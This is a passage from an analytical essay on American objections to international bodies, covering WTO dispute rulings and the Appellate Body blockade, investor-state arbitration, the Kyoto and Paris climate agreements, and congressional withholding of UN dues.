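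The 1994 act that approved the agreement contained other protections. Section 102, reprinted in the U.S. Copyright Office's *The Uruguay Round Agreements Act of 1994* (1994), states that no provision of the WTO agreements that conflicts with American law "shall have effect". Only the federal government can ask a court to strike down a state law for breaching the agreements. A WTO ruling therefore does not change American law until Congress or the executive branch acts on it.

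Section 125 requires the administration to report every five years on the costs and benefits of membership. Any member of Congress may then propose a resolution withdrawing approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Seeking Withdrawal of Congressional Approval of the WTO Agreement*. The president can veto such a resolution. The House has voted on two, and both failed by wide margins.

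| Date | Chamber | Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 November 1994 | House | Approve the agreement | 288 | 146 |
| 1 December 1994 | Senate | Waive budget rules (60 votes needed) | 68 | 32 |
| 1 December 1994 | Senate | Approve the agreement | 76 | 24 |
| 21 June 2000 | House | Withdraw approval | 56 | 363 |
| 9 June 2005 | House | Withdraw approval | 86 | 338 |

The budget vote was the closest in the Senate. Lower tariffs would reduce federal revenue, so supporters needed 60 senators to waive the deficit rules. Congress approved the agreement as an ordinary law, not a treaty. The Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe had argued that the Constitution required a two-thirds Senate vote, but three days before the vote he told senators that the administration's opposing arguments were "powerful and plausible". The 76 votes for the agreement would have met the two-thirds requirement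 anyway. Fordham and Flynn compare these votes with those on the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) a year earlier to separate opinions about trade from opinions about international rules.

### How free Congress was to ignore a ruling

Bork and Dole were right about the law, but a ruling can still put strong pressure on Congress. An American law required shops to label beef and pork with the countries where the animals were born, raised and slaughtered. Canada and Mexico complained that the cost of tracking animals led American meatpackers to avoid foreign ones. The WTO ruled for them and in December 2015 authorised about $1 billion a year in tariffs on American goods. Congress repealed the labelling requirement for beef and pork within weeks.

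Congress made that decision itself, but mainly to protect exporters from the tariffs. Small countries have much less leverage. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on online gambling, but could impose sanctions worth only $21 million a year, and the United States did not change its law. The objection that foreigners can overturn American laws is therefore legally wrong, but a large trading partner that wins a case can make a law expensive to keep.

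### The blockade of the Appellate Body

The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals of panel rulings, is meant to have seven members, three of whom decide each case. Every WTO government must accept each appointment, so any one government can block a new member, even though the 1994 agreement took away its power to block a ruling.

Barack Obama's administration was the first to use the American power to block appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. In 2011 it declined to support a second term for the American member, Jennifer Hillman, and in 2016 it blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang of South Korea, arguing that he had helped decide questions the parties had not raised. From 2017 Donald Trump's administration blocked every appointment. On 11 December 2019 the Appellate Body was left with one member, too few to hear new appeals. The last member's term ended in November 2020,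 and Joe Biden's administration continued to block appointments.

The Office of the United States Trade Representative made the fullest American case against the Appellate Body in its *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020). Its central charge was that the judges had created obligations that governments never accepted, although the WTO agreement says that rulings cannot add to members' obligations. The office also complained that the judges missed their 90-day deadline and let former judges continue serving.

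The dispute over "zeroing" shows what the United States meant by overreach. A company is dumping if it sells goods abroad for less than it charges at home, and the importing country may add a duty to make up the difference. Suppose a foreign steelmaker makes one sale at $10 below its home price and another of the same size at $10 above it. On average, it is not dumping. American officials would count the second sale as zero instead of letting it offset the first, so they would find dumping and impose a duty.

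The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against zeroing. The United States replied that the anti-dumping agreement does not clearly forbid the method, and that one of its clauses requires panels to accept a government's interpretation if the text permits more than one. American negotiators had insisted on that clause to limit the judges' power. The judges could reasonably have thought zeroing unfair, but the clause seems to have little purpose if it did not apply to a disputed calculation like this one.

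Others blame American protectionism. In *Statement on USTR Report on the Appellate Body* (2020), a critic on a trade law blog called the report "sophomoric" and said the United States had lost more cases than any other country because it kept breaking the rules. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* describes a milder defence of the judges, that the texts were vague and they lacked resources. The missed deadlines seem a poor reason to shut down a court, but the complaint about new obligations is more serious. It is close to Jeremy Rabkin's main worry about international bodies, and governments could not easily correct the judges because changing or reinterpreting the rules required consensus in practice.

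Because of the blockade, a government that loses before a panel can again veto the ruling by appealing to a body with no members. In December 2022 panels found that Trump's tariffs on steel and aluminium broke the rules and that national security did not excuse them. Biden's administration appealed and argued, in the spirit of the Connally reservation, that only the United States could judge its own security needs. Other governments can use this veto too, as China did in 2023 when it appealed a panel ruling against its retaliatory tariffs on American goods.

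Some WTO members, including the European Union, China and Japan, have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them. Trump's second administration remains in the WTO but has set different tariffs for different countries, despite its basic rule that a member must treat all the others alike. In a December 2025 paper on reform, the administration argued that this rule no longer suited the times. The WTO's General Council met in October 2026 and reached no decisions on reform, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

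On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, presented the 102nd proposal to fill the vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body, and the United States refused again. It said it had identified 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). At the same meeting Brazil asked for a panel to examine new American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent on its goods. The United States objected, but a government can block such a request only once. Even if Brazil gets a panel and wins, the United States can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

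### TransCanada and the Keystone pipeline

Investor-state arbitration lets companies bring claims against governments, which only other governments can do at the WTO. The United States included it in NAFTA and most of its later trade agreements. In these agreements, governments promise not to discriminate against each other's investors and to compensate them for expropriation, which can include regulations that amount to taking their property. An investor who thinks a government has broken these promises can start arbitration. Each side usually picks one arbitrator, and they agree on a third.

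TransCanada, a Canadian company, wanted to build the Keystone XL pipeline to carry oil from Alberta to Nebraska. In 2008 it first applied for the presidential permit it needed to cross the border, and Obama refused one in November 2015, partly because he thought approval would undercut American leadership on climate change. In 2016 the company began a NAFTA claim for more than $15 billion. It argued that the refusal was political and discriminatory, since the State Department's own review had found that the pipeline was unlikely to have much effect on emissions. It also sued in a federal court in Texas to overturn the decision.

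The arbitrators could have awarded the company billions of dollars for Obama's refusal to grant the permit, though they could not have ordered him to grant it. An American pipeline company in the same position could only have gone to court.

Trump approved the pipeline in March 2017, and TransCanada dropped both cases. Biden revoked the permit on his first day in office in January 2021. The company, by then called TC Energy, filed a new claim for more than $15 billion. NAFTA had ended in July 2020, but its replacement let investors bring claims about older investments for another three years. In July 2024 the arbitrators dismissed the case two to one, without deciding whether Biden had treated the company unfairly. The majority held that the three-year provision did not cover government actions taken after NAFTA ended.

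### The fight over the Trans-Pacific Partnership

The Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) was a trade agreement among twelve countries, including the United States and Japan but not China. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, attacked its arbitration provisions in the *Washington Post* in February 2015. If the United States banned a toxic petrol additive, she argued, a foreign manufacturer could skip the American courts and ask arbitrators for compensation, and no American court could review the merits of their decision.

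Warren thought the arbitrators had a conflict of interest, because many were lawyers who represented companies in some cases and judged governments in others. She also objected that only investors could bring claims, so a union that thought Vietnam was breaking the agreement's labour rules would have to persuade a government to act. She appealed to conservatives too, arguing that the provisions took power from courts created under the Constitution.

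Many conservatives already agreed. In a 2014 Supreme Court dissent, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a state that accepts investor-state arbitration lets private adjudicators review its policies and effectively annul the acts of its legislature, executive and courts. Robert Lighthizer, Trump's first trade representative, later told Congress that arbitration could "overrule" the entire American court system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026).

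A case from Mississippi gave that fear some basis, because international arbitrators judged the conduct of an American court, although they had no power to reverse its verdict. In 1995 a jury ordered Loewen, a Canadian funeral company, to pay $500 million in a dispute with a local competitor. Loewen needed a $625 million bond to appeal without paying first, so it settled for $175 million and brought a NAFTA claim. In 2003 the arbitrators called the trial a disgrace but dismissed the claim, partly because Loewen had reorganised itself as an American company.

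The Obama administration replied that the United States had faced 17 such claims, 13 of which had concluded, and had never lost. Warren's additive example closely resembled one of those victories. Methanex, a Canadian company, had sought about $970 million over California's ban on a petrol additive, and in 2005 the arbitrators rejected the claim and ordered Methanex to pay the government's legal costs. The administration also pointed out that arbitrators could award money but not strike down a law. Supporters saw the system as a reciprocal bargain that protected American investors in countries with weaker courts.

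The United States' winning record in investor-state arbitration is good evidence that ordinary American regulation was fairly safe, but weaker evidence that the system was harmless. Abner Mikva, a former federal judge and an arbitrator in the Loewen case, later recalled American officials warning him that if the United States lost the case, it could lose NAFTA. If other arbitrators felt similar pressure, the record may partly reflect the country's political influence.

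Canada's experience also supports the critics. According to a 2019 government summary, American investors had won C$205 million in damages and settlements from Canada under NAFTA. In 1998 Canada lifted a ban on trade in a petrol additive and paid the American company Ethyl about $13 million to settle its claim. A Canadian panel on trade between provinces had also ruled against the ban, so Ethyl's claim was probably not the only reason Canada lifted it. But the case shows that a government may drop a regulation in response to a claim, even though arbitrators have no power to strike the regulation down.

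In May 2015 the Senate rejected Senator Elizabeth Warren's attempt to deny fast-track votes to trade agreements with investor arbitration. The United States and eleven other countries signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership in February 2016, but Congress never voted on it, and Trump withdrew in January 2017. He had campaigned mainly on lost factory jobs, so the withdrawal is weak evidence that the sovereignty objection had influence. The other eleven countries went ahead without the United States.

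### The agreement with Mexico and Canada

The renegotiation of NAFTA is better evidence, because it changed the arbitration rules themselves. Lighthizer asked why foreign investors should have more procedural rights than Americans. He also thought arbitration encouraged companies to move jobs abroad by giving them free insurance against political risk. The oil industry wanted to keep arbitration, and some members of Congress warned that they would not support an agreement with weaker investor protections.

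The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which took effect in July 2020, ended investor-state claims between the United States and Canada. Between the United States and Mexico, it limited most investors to claims of discrimination or outright seizure, and normally required them to spend 30 months in local courts first. Companies with certain government contracts, in sectors such as oil, electricity and telecommunications, kept broader rights. Despite the threat to withhold votes if arbitration became weaker, the Senate approved the agreement 89–10, and Warren voted for it.

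The USMCA kept some forms of foreign judgment. Panels with members from two of the countries can still review anti-dumping duties in place of American courts, and governments can bring cases against each other. In December 2022 a panel ruled against the American method of calculating how much of a car came from North America, but by mid-2026 the three countries had not resolved the dispute.

Lighthizer also obtained an expiry date for the agreement, which ends in 2036 unless all three countries agree to extend it. They must review it together after six years. He argued that this gave Congress more oversight than an "eternal" agreement would. Some members of Congress worried that the uncertainty would discourage investment.

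At the first review of the USMCA, on 1 July 2026, Canada and Mexico supported a 16-year extension and the United States refused. The agreement stays in force, but the countries must review it every year until they agree to extend it or it expires, according to a second *USMCA Joint Review* (2026) by the Congressional Research Service, updated that September. The United States complained mainly about trade deficits and particular industries. Because Mexico favors its state electricity company, investor arbitration could still come up in the talks. In November the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, met Trump in China and described the negotiations as "two steps forward, one step back", as Percival (2026) reported in *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact*.

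### Corporate power and foreign power

Progressives and conservatives used many of the same words against these tribunals but wanted to protect different things. Warren and Nader objected to companies gaining power over democratic regulation. Nader also defended other countries' regulations, asking in *Notes from Nader* whether Europeans would still have the right to ban untested biotech products. Schlafly and Lighthizer objected to foreigners gaining power over American law, whether or not a company benefited.

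The difference is clearer when an international body enforces rules that progressives like. House Democrats insisted on stronger labour provisions in the USMCA, including a "rapid response" procedure under which an international panel can investigate whether a factory, usually in Mexico, has denied its workers the right to organise. Someone who opposed international panels on principle would have objected to this too. The procedure applies to American factories only in narrow circumstances, so conservatives also had little reason to fight it.

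Conservatives disagreed about investor arbitration, because many valued it as a protection for private property. Lighthizer's position therefore put him closer to some Democrats than to the Republicans who wanted to keep NAFTA's rules.

Both sides object to the tribunals' lack of accountability, since Americans did not elect them and cannot easily remove them. Both also complained about the WTO's secret hearings. But they prefer different remedies. Open hearings and a right for unions to bring cases would address some of Warren's complaints but none of Lighthizer's. American judges would satisfy many conservatives, but companies could still seek compensation for new regulations.

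Progressives have since applied their argument to technology. The USMCA generally bars governments from demanding a company's source code, or the algorithms in it, as a condition of selling software, although regulators may ask for them in a specific investigation. A member government that wanted routine access to AI systems' code would have to fit its law within that exception or another in the agreement. In 2023 Biden's trade representative, Katherine Tai, withdrew American support for similar digital trade rules at the WTO, saying that the country needed room to decide how to regulate technology companies.

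## Kyoto and the demand for equal climate obligations

The main argument against the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate agreement, was that it bound the United States more tightly than its rivals. It set emission limits for rich countries but none for China or India. In the fights over courts, inspectors and trade tribunals, this complaint was usually secondary. The protocol never reached the Senate, and later presidents looked for climate agreements that didn't need a Senate vote.

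### Why developing countries were exempt

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which opened for signature in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, rests on the principle that countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under this principle, every member should help protect the climate, but rich countries should act first because they had produced most of the extra greenhouse gases in the atmosphere and could better afford to cut emissions.

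An annex to the convention listed the industrialised countries, including the United States and the former Soviet bloc, which would aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The aim was not legally binding because the United States had insisted on that, according to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*. The Senate approved the convention by voice vote with no opposition. During the hearings, George H. W. Bush's administration had promised to send the Senate any later protocol with binding targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements on Climate Change* (2010).

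By 1995 most industrialised countries were on course to miss the voluntary aim. The convention's members met in Berlin that April and agreed to negotiate stronger commitments for industrialised countries and no new ones for anyone else. The exemption covered 129 countries, including China, India, Mexico, Brazil and South Korea.

There was a reasonable case for the exemption, since the average American then emitted about seven times as much carbon dioxide as the average Chinese person. But China's total emissions were growing fast. Senators expected them to exceed those of the United States by 2015, and that happened around 2006.

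### The Byrd-Hagel resolution

Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, wrote a resolution against the Berlin terms. Under the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), the United States should not sign a climate agreement that did either of two things:

- set new emission limits for industrialised countries, unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries "within the same compliance period"
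- seriously harmed the American economy.

The Senate adopted the resolution on 25 July 1997 by 95 votes to 0. It was not binding, but 65 senators had sponsored it, and a treaty needs 67 votes if every senator takes part.

Hagel and Byrd disagreed about climate change. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), Hagel said that scientists had not established that there was a problem. Byrd thought the evidence justified acting at once and called himself a "global environmentalist". John Kerry of Massachusetts, who also wanted a treaty, said that some of the sponsors did not.

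Senators who favoured climate action had several reasons to vote for the resolution. Max Baucus of Montana argued that a treaty binding only industrialised countries would address 60 per cent of the problem. Such a treaty might also move factories abroad without reducing emissions. Hagel quoted a draft study for the Department of Energy, which found that limits on six energy-intensive industries would mainly shift their output and emissions to countries outside the agreement. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, estimated that the treaty would eliminate at least 1.25 million jobs, a serious matter for Democrats. Patty Murray of Washington said the resolution would strengthen American negotiators' bargaining position.

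Supporters also read the resolution as allowing easier terms for developing countries. Byrd said that these countries would not have to meet the same targets and could start modestly. Kerry had not sponsored the resolution because the phrase "same compliance period" worried him, but he decided that the phrase would let a poor country take five or more extra years if it was making a genuine effort. According to Baucus, even the State Department official in charge of the negotiations called the resolution "largely on the button".

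Other senators read the same words more strictly. Mitch McConnell of Kentucky wanted every country to accept the same emission levels and timetables. Jon Kyl complained that a shared timetable would be worthless if China could choose an easy target. The vote is therefore strong evidence that the Senate would have rejected a treaty that exempted China, but poor evidence of what senators would have accepted.

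### A treaty the Senate never received

Negotiators in Kyoto kept the exemption that December, so developing countries had no targets. The United States would have had to cut its emissions to an average of 7 per cent below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty*.

Bill Clinton had promised in October that the United States would accept no binding obligations "unless key developing nations meaningfully participate", a pledge the Kansas Legislature (1998) quoted in its own resolution. This condition was looser than Byrd and Hagel's, but Kyoto did not meet it either. Clinton's administration signed Kyoto in November 1998 but said it would not send the protocol to the Senate until developing countries made commitments, which they never did.

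George W. Bush rejected Kyoto in March 2001 in a letter to Hagel and three other Republican senators. He repeated the resolution's objections that the protocol exempted most of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy. He also cited the 95–0 vote. Other countries brought the protocol into force in 2005 without the United States.

### How Paris avoided a Senate vote

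The Paris Agreement of December 2015 dropped Kyoto's division between countries with and without targets. Every member sets its own target, reports on its progress and submits a new, more ambitious target every five years. Members are legally required to submit a target but not to meet it.

American politics did much to shape this design. Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister who chaired the talks, had said that June that the agreement needed a form that would not have to go to Congress, because Congress would refuse it. On the last day, American officials noticed that the final draft used "shall" where they had expected "should" in the sentence on developed countries setting economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. "Shall" would have created a legal duty and given Republicans a much better argument that the Senate had to vote. Kerry, by then secretary of state, would not accept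 the text until the organisers changed the word.

Barack Obama then joined the Paris Agreement by executive agreement in September 2016. Reason reported that his administration treated it as subsidiary to the 1992 convention. Republicans replied that a major climate agreement was a treaty whatever the president called it. Obama had the stronger narrow legal argument, because the 1992 promise to the Senate covered binding targets and Paris had none. But the Republicans were right that negotiators had chosen the agreement's form to avoid a Senate vote they would have lost.

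### Two exits from Paris and one from the convention

Since Obama had joined alone, his successors could leave and return alone.

| Agreement | Step | President | Formal notice or acceptance | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Joined | Obama | 3 September 2016 | 4 November 2016 |
| Paris | Left | Trump | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
| Paris | Rejoined | Biden | 20 January 2021 | 19 February 2021 |
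| Paris | Left | Trump | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
| 1992 convention | Leaving | Trump | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2027 |

The first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement was slow because the agreement barred members from giving notice for three years and then required them to wait another year. Donald Trump announced the withdrawal in June 2017, but it took effect only the day after the 2020 presidential election. Joe Biden rejoined the agreement within weeks of taking office.

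Conservatives looked for a more lasting way out of the Paris Agreement. In December 2020 some of them urged Trump to send it to the Senate as a treaty, The Washington Times (2020) reported, which would have put "a huge obstacle" in Biden's way. Trump did not do so. In March 2024, E&E News described a different plan among his allies, which was to leave the 1992 convention as well. Only members of the convention can belong to Paris, and a later president might need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate to rejoin either. Mandy Gunasekara, a former Trump official who helped write the conservative policy plan Project 2025, called this "a more permanent response".

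On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the government to withdraw from the convention, along with 65 other international bodies. According to the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), the order defined withdrawal from UN entities as ending participation and funding "to the extent permitted by law". It was therefore unclear at first whether the United States would formally leave. The formal notice followed on 27 February, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). No other country has left the convention.

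The United States is still legally a member until February 2027, but it took no part in the November 2026 climate talks in Turkey. Democrats, who had just won the midterm elections, planned to send a congressional delegation of 19 instead, according to Al-Monitor's *US lawmakers will go to UN climate talks in Turkey* (2026). The delegation could not negotiate for the country.

### Can a president leave alone?

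Sheldon Whitehouse, the senior Democrat on the Senate's environment committee, called the withdrawal illegal because the Senate had approved the convention. Axios' *Trump's exit from UN climate groups ignites legal debate* (2026) contrasted his view with that of Susan Biniaz, a former American climate negotiator, who opposed leaving but thought it lawful.

The best argument for Whitehouse's side comes from Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser. His "mirror image rule" holds that leaving an agreement should require about as much approval as joining it (Nevitt and Patel, 2026, *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*). Under this rule, a president would need approval from either Congress or two-thirds of the Senate to leave a treaty.

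Contrary to his position, presidents have ended treaties alone for decades, and the Supreme Court declined to stop Carter from doing so in 1979. According to the *Restatement (Fourth)*, an influential summary of American foreign relations law, a president may do this if the treaty allows withdrawal and neither the Senate nor Congress has restricted it. The climate convention allows any member to leave on a year's notice, and Congress has never restricted withdrawal from it as it did for NATO in 2023.

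It would also be hard to find someone who could sue. A plaintiff must show a specific injury that a court could remedy, and the convention does not require the United States to cut emissions by any particular amount. Scholars interviewed for *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty* (Schonhardt, 2026) said that a state with flooded roads would struggle to prove that leaving the convention had caused the damage. The same lack of binding targets that makes membership hard to defend in court made the convention easy for the Senate to approve in 1992.

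### Can a later president rejoin alone?

Galbraith (2020), in *Rejoining Treaties*, argues that the Senate's original consent to a treaty survives a withdrawal, so a later president could rely on it to rejoin. She reasons that Senate resolutions of consent rarely contain an expiry date, that presidents already ratify treaties years after the Senate has approved them, and that a president could otherwise erase a Senate decision single-handedly. Similarly, George W. Bush took the United States back into UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 2003, apparently on the authority of the law under which it had first joined.

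The law professor Curtis Bradley thinks the Senate would have to vote again. One argument for his view is that the Senate consented to a single ratification of the convention, which the first President Bush completed in 1992. The UNESCO precedent is also imperfect, because a statute stays in force until Congress repeals it, and a Senate resolution may not work the same way. No court has decided the question.

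If Galbraith is right, a president who took office in January 2029 could return the United States to the convention after 90 days and to Paris 30 days later, unless Congress had cancelled the 1992 consent. If Bradley is right, one president can end American membership and 34 senators can then block its return. Project 2025's supporters hoped for the second outcome. Either way, other governments have reason to discount American climate promises, because the country has already reversed its position on Paris three times.

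### Competition or sovereignty

In 1997 the objection was mainly about competition. The Byrd-Hagel resolution does not mention foreign judges, inspectors or UN votes. Hagel did ask in the debate whether an international agency would inspect American companies and perhaps shut them down, but he raised this as a worry "beyond the fairness and economic harm issues" in his resolution. Kerry called it a red herring, as Dole had called the sovereignty argument against the WTO. Kerry argued that the United States already policed trade and arms agreements without giving up its sovereignty.

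Sovereignty became more prominent in American objections to climate agreements as the obligations in those agreements became weaker. Kyoto would have imposed a binding target, while Paris let the United States choose its own and had no penalty for missing it. Yet in 2017 Trump described leaving Paris as a reassertion of American sovereignty. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) accused many of the organizations the country was leaving of promoting "radical climate policies" and "global governance".

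Paul Bledsoe, a former Clinton climate official, told E&E News that leaving agreements that required so little was "culture-war symbolism". That is probably too dismissive, since opponents could reasonably object that Obama had made a major commitment without the Senate. White House lawyers also worried in 2017 that weakening Obama's target while staying in Paris would invite lawsuits. But the legal risk was small because the target was not binding, and a president who disliked it could have replaced it.

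If China had accepted binding limits in 1997, that would probably have satisfied Byrd, Baucus and Kerry, provided the cost at home was tolerable. But even if all 45 Democrats had voted yes, a treaty would have needed 22 Republicans. Hagel doubted that there was a problem to solve, and Kyl opposed any binding limits on the United States. McConnell demanded identical emission levels, which China, with far lower emissions per person, was never likely to accept. Limits on China would have given companies less reason to move factories there, but Americans would still have paid more for electricity from coal, so the treaty could have failed the resolution's test of economic harm.

 

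Later events suggest the same thing, though they are an imperfect test because China has only made voluntary pledges. In November 2014 Xi Jinping promised Obama that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. McConnell replied that the deal required China to do "nothing at all" for 16 years. In September 2025 China promised that by 2035 its total greenhouse gas emissions would be 7 to 10 per cent below their peak. Trump had given notice eight months earlier that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, and he went on to leave the convention too.

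## United Nations dues, the World Health Organization and the exits of 2025–2026

The January 2026 order that began the American exit from the climate convention also covered 65 other international bodies. The White House justified leaving them partly as a way to save taxpayers' money. Since 1985 Congress has often withheld payments to the United Nations, usually to force changes there rather than to leave. Donald Trump's second administration has both withheld UN dues and pulled out of dozens of bodies connected to the UN.

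### How the UN gets its money

UN members must pay dues, called assessed contributions, that fund the regular budget, peacekeeping missions and most of the specialised agencies. The General Assembly sets each country's share of the regular budget every three years, based mainly on national income. Governments can also make voluntary contributions, which support bodies such as the World Food Programme and the children's fund UNICEF. Nearly three-quarters of the UN's funding is voluntary, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026).

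The United States owes 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget, the highest share of any member. For 2026, its share was about $759 million, while 28 countries owed $34,504 each. Yet every country has one vote in the General Assembly. Schaefer (2026), a scholar at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, gave these figures to a House subcommittee in *Leveraging US Funding and Influence for Reform in the United Nations*, speaking for neither party. The figures explain much of the appeal of objections to funding the UN, since the countries that could outvote the United States on spending pay very little of the budget.

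Schaefer reports that in 2024 the United States paid UN organisations $3.2 billion in dues and another $11 billion in voluntary contributions. Congress and the president could have stopped these contributions at any time without breaking a treaty.

A member that refuses to pay its dues breaks a treaty, but the UN has little power to collect them. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly once its arrears equal the dues for the previous two years. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union and France refused to pay for peacekeeping missions they opposed. The United States wanted the Soviet Union to lose its vote, but backed down in August 1965 and said it reserved the right to make exceptions of its own.

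### The Kassebaum-Solomon amendment

Congress made a large exception in 1985, when the United States was paying 25 per cent of the UN's regular budget. An amendment by two Republicans, Senator Nancy Kassebaum of Kansas and Representative Gerald Solomon of New York, limited American payments to 20 per cent until the UN gave its members votes on budget matters "proportionate to the contribution of each" (quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *The Legal Case for Cutting U.S. Funding for the United Nations*).

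Weighted voting would have required a change to the Charter, which poorer countries were unlikely to accept. Kassebaum later indicated that she would settle for a budget committee in which the largest contributors had strong influence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials Cheer Adoption of Fiscal Reform by United Nations*. In December 1986 the General Assembly agreed that a key committee would decide the budget by consensus. Vernon Walters, the American ambassador, called this a "two-way veto" because either the large contributors or the poorer majority could block an agreement. The Christian Science Monitor's *UN reform vote improves prospect of restored US funding* put the money withheld under the amendment at about $42 million.

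Congress then released American dues in stages as the UN made further changes. Congress wanted a smaller UN staff and fewer Soviet employees on fixed-term contracts. In September 1988 Ronald Reagan certified that the UN was making progress, and payments resumed. A 2006 history by the Congressional Research Service records that the Assembly had adopted its budgets by consensus since 1988.

The amendment therefore achieved something close to what Kassebaum wanted. It partly answered the complaint that an international majority could spend Americans' money without their agreement. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Meeting Our U.N. Obligations* praised the result but pointed out that the United States had broken its own obligations to get it. By 1988 the country owed the UN system more than $500 million.

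In 1993 Congress withheld a smaller sum, 10 per cent of American dues to the regular budget, until the UN created an independent office to investigate waste and fraud. The General Assembly created one in July 1994.

### The peacekeeping cap and the Helms-Biden deal

The cost of UN peacekeeping rose about tenfold between 1988 and 1994, and the UN billed the United States for more than 30 per cent of it. After the failures in Somalia, Bosnia and Rwanda, Congress capped the American share at 25 per cent. The UN did not recognise the cap and kept billing above it. The cap did not reform the UN by itself, but the growing American debt gave Congress something to bargain with, as the Heritage Foundation's *Time for a New Helms-Biden Agreement to Reform the United Nations* explains.

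Jesse Helms and Joe Biden, who had helped negotiate the Senate's conditions on the chemical weapons treaty, wrote the deal on US arrears to the United Nations. Congress passed it in November 1999, when the United States was close to losing its vote in the General Assembly. It authorised $819 million for the arrears, in instalments of $100 million, $475 million and $244 million. It also cancelled $107 million that the UN owed the United States, bringing the total to $926 million. According to Waller's *Finances*, the UN said it was owed $1.8 billion.

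The money came with about two dozen conditions. Some were easy to meet, such as a certificate that the UN had not taxed Americans. The hardest were cuts in the American share of the regular budget, from 25 to 22 per cent, and of peacekeeping costs, from about 30 to 25 per cent. Other members would have to make up the difference. The Los Angeles Times' *Many at U.N. Not Satisfied by U.S. Dues Deal* (1999) reported that many diplomats resented this because the United States was asking for a discount before it had paid its old bills.

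In January 2000, Helms told the UN Security Council that if the UN tried to impose its authority on Americans without their consent, it would invite a confrontation and, eventually, American withdrawal. He was still willing to fund the UN if it accepted his terms.

The Assembly agreed to new shares that December. The United States got its 22 per cent, but its peacekeeping share at first fell only to about 28 per cent, and later to about 26.5 per cent. The media owner Ted Turner offered $34 million to cover the gap for other countries in the first year. Congress accepted the result and released the largest instalment soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

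The Helms-Biden deal permanently reduced American dues, but new arrears began to build up within a few years, partly because of the peacekeeping cap. Global Policy Forum described a large repayment by Barack Obama's administration in 2009. The cap is still in force, and the American share of peacekeeping costs is now about 26.1 per cent. On a budget of $5.4 billion, the cap alone adds about $60 million a year to the debt.

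### UNESCO and Palestinian membership

The law that cut off US funding to UNESCO left no room for negotiation. In 1989 the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) applied to join the WHO, which postponed a decision after the United States threatened to stop paying. In 1990 Congress wrote that threat into law, banning funding for any UN body that admitted the PLO as a member. A second law, from 1994, extends the ban to UN bodies that admit any group lacking the internationally recognised attributes of a state.

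UNESCO's members admitted Palestine in October 2011 by 107 votes to 14. Obama's administration opposed the decision and had to stop paying at once, because the two laws barring the funding did not let the president make an exception. The United States remained a member but lost its vote in UNESCO's General Conference in November 2013, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Funding to the United Nations System* notes. Trump's first administration withdrew the country from UNESCO at the end of 2018.

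Congress passed a waiver in December 2022, and the United States rejoined UNESCO under Biden in July 2023 to limit Chinese influence (Axios, *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes*, 2025). Two years later Trump announced another withdrawal. His administration objected to Palestine's membership and to what a spokeswoman called "woke, divisive cultural and social causes". It also objected to UNESCO's attention to the UN's development goals, which it called "globalist" (Cottiero and Haggard, *Here We Go Again*, 2025). The withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026.

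The funding ban won no concessions from UNESCO, and Palestine is still a member. The ban may have discouraged other agencies from admitting Palestine, as it had discouraged the WHO. The UN could satisfy the Kassebaum amendment by changing a budget procedure, but UNESCO could satisfy Congress only by expelling a member that most of the others had just voted to admit.

### Arrears in 2026

Trump's second administration went much further than Congress had in the 1980s. It paid nothing towards the UN's regular budget in 2025, although it sent about $680 million for peacekeeping that October. In July 2025, at Trump's request, Congress cancelled about $1 billion it had already approved for accounts that fund the UN and other international organisations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2025).

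| Date | Owed to the regular budget | Owed for peacekeeping |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2025 | $1.5 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 30 April 2026 | $2.04 billion | $2.25 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | $1.31 billion | $2.95 billion |

In January 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned of "imminent financial collapse". He told members that the UN had managed late payments before but the situation was now "categorically different", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The United States paid $160 million in February. In August the administration told Congress that it planned to pay $850 million more, including $725 million for the regular budget, according to ABC News' *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026). Regular-budget arrears had fallen by almost exactly $725 million by the end of September, so that payment probably arrived.

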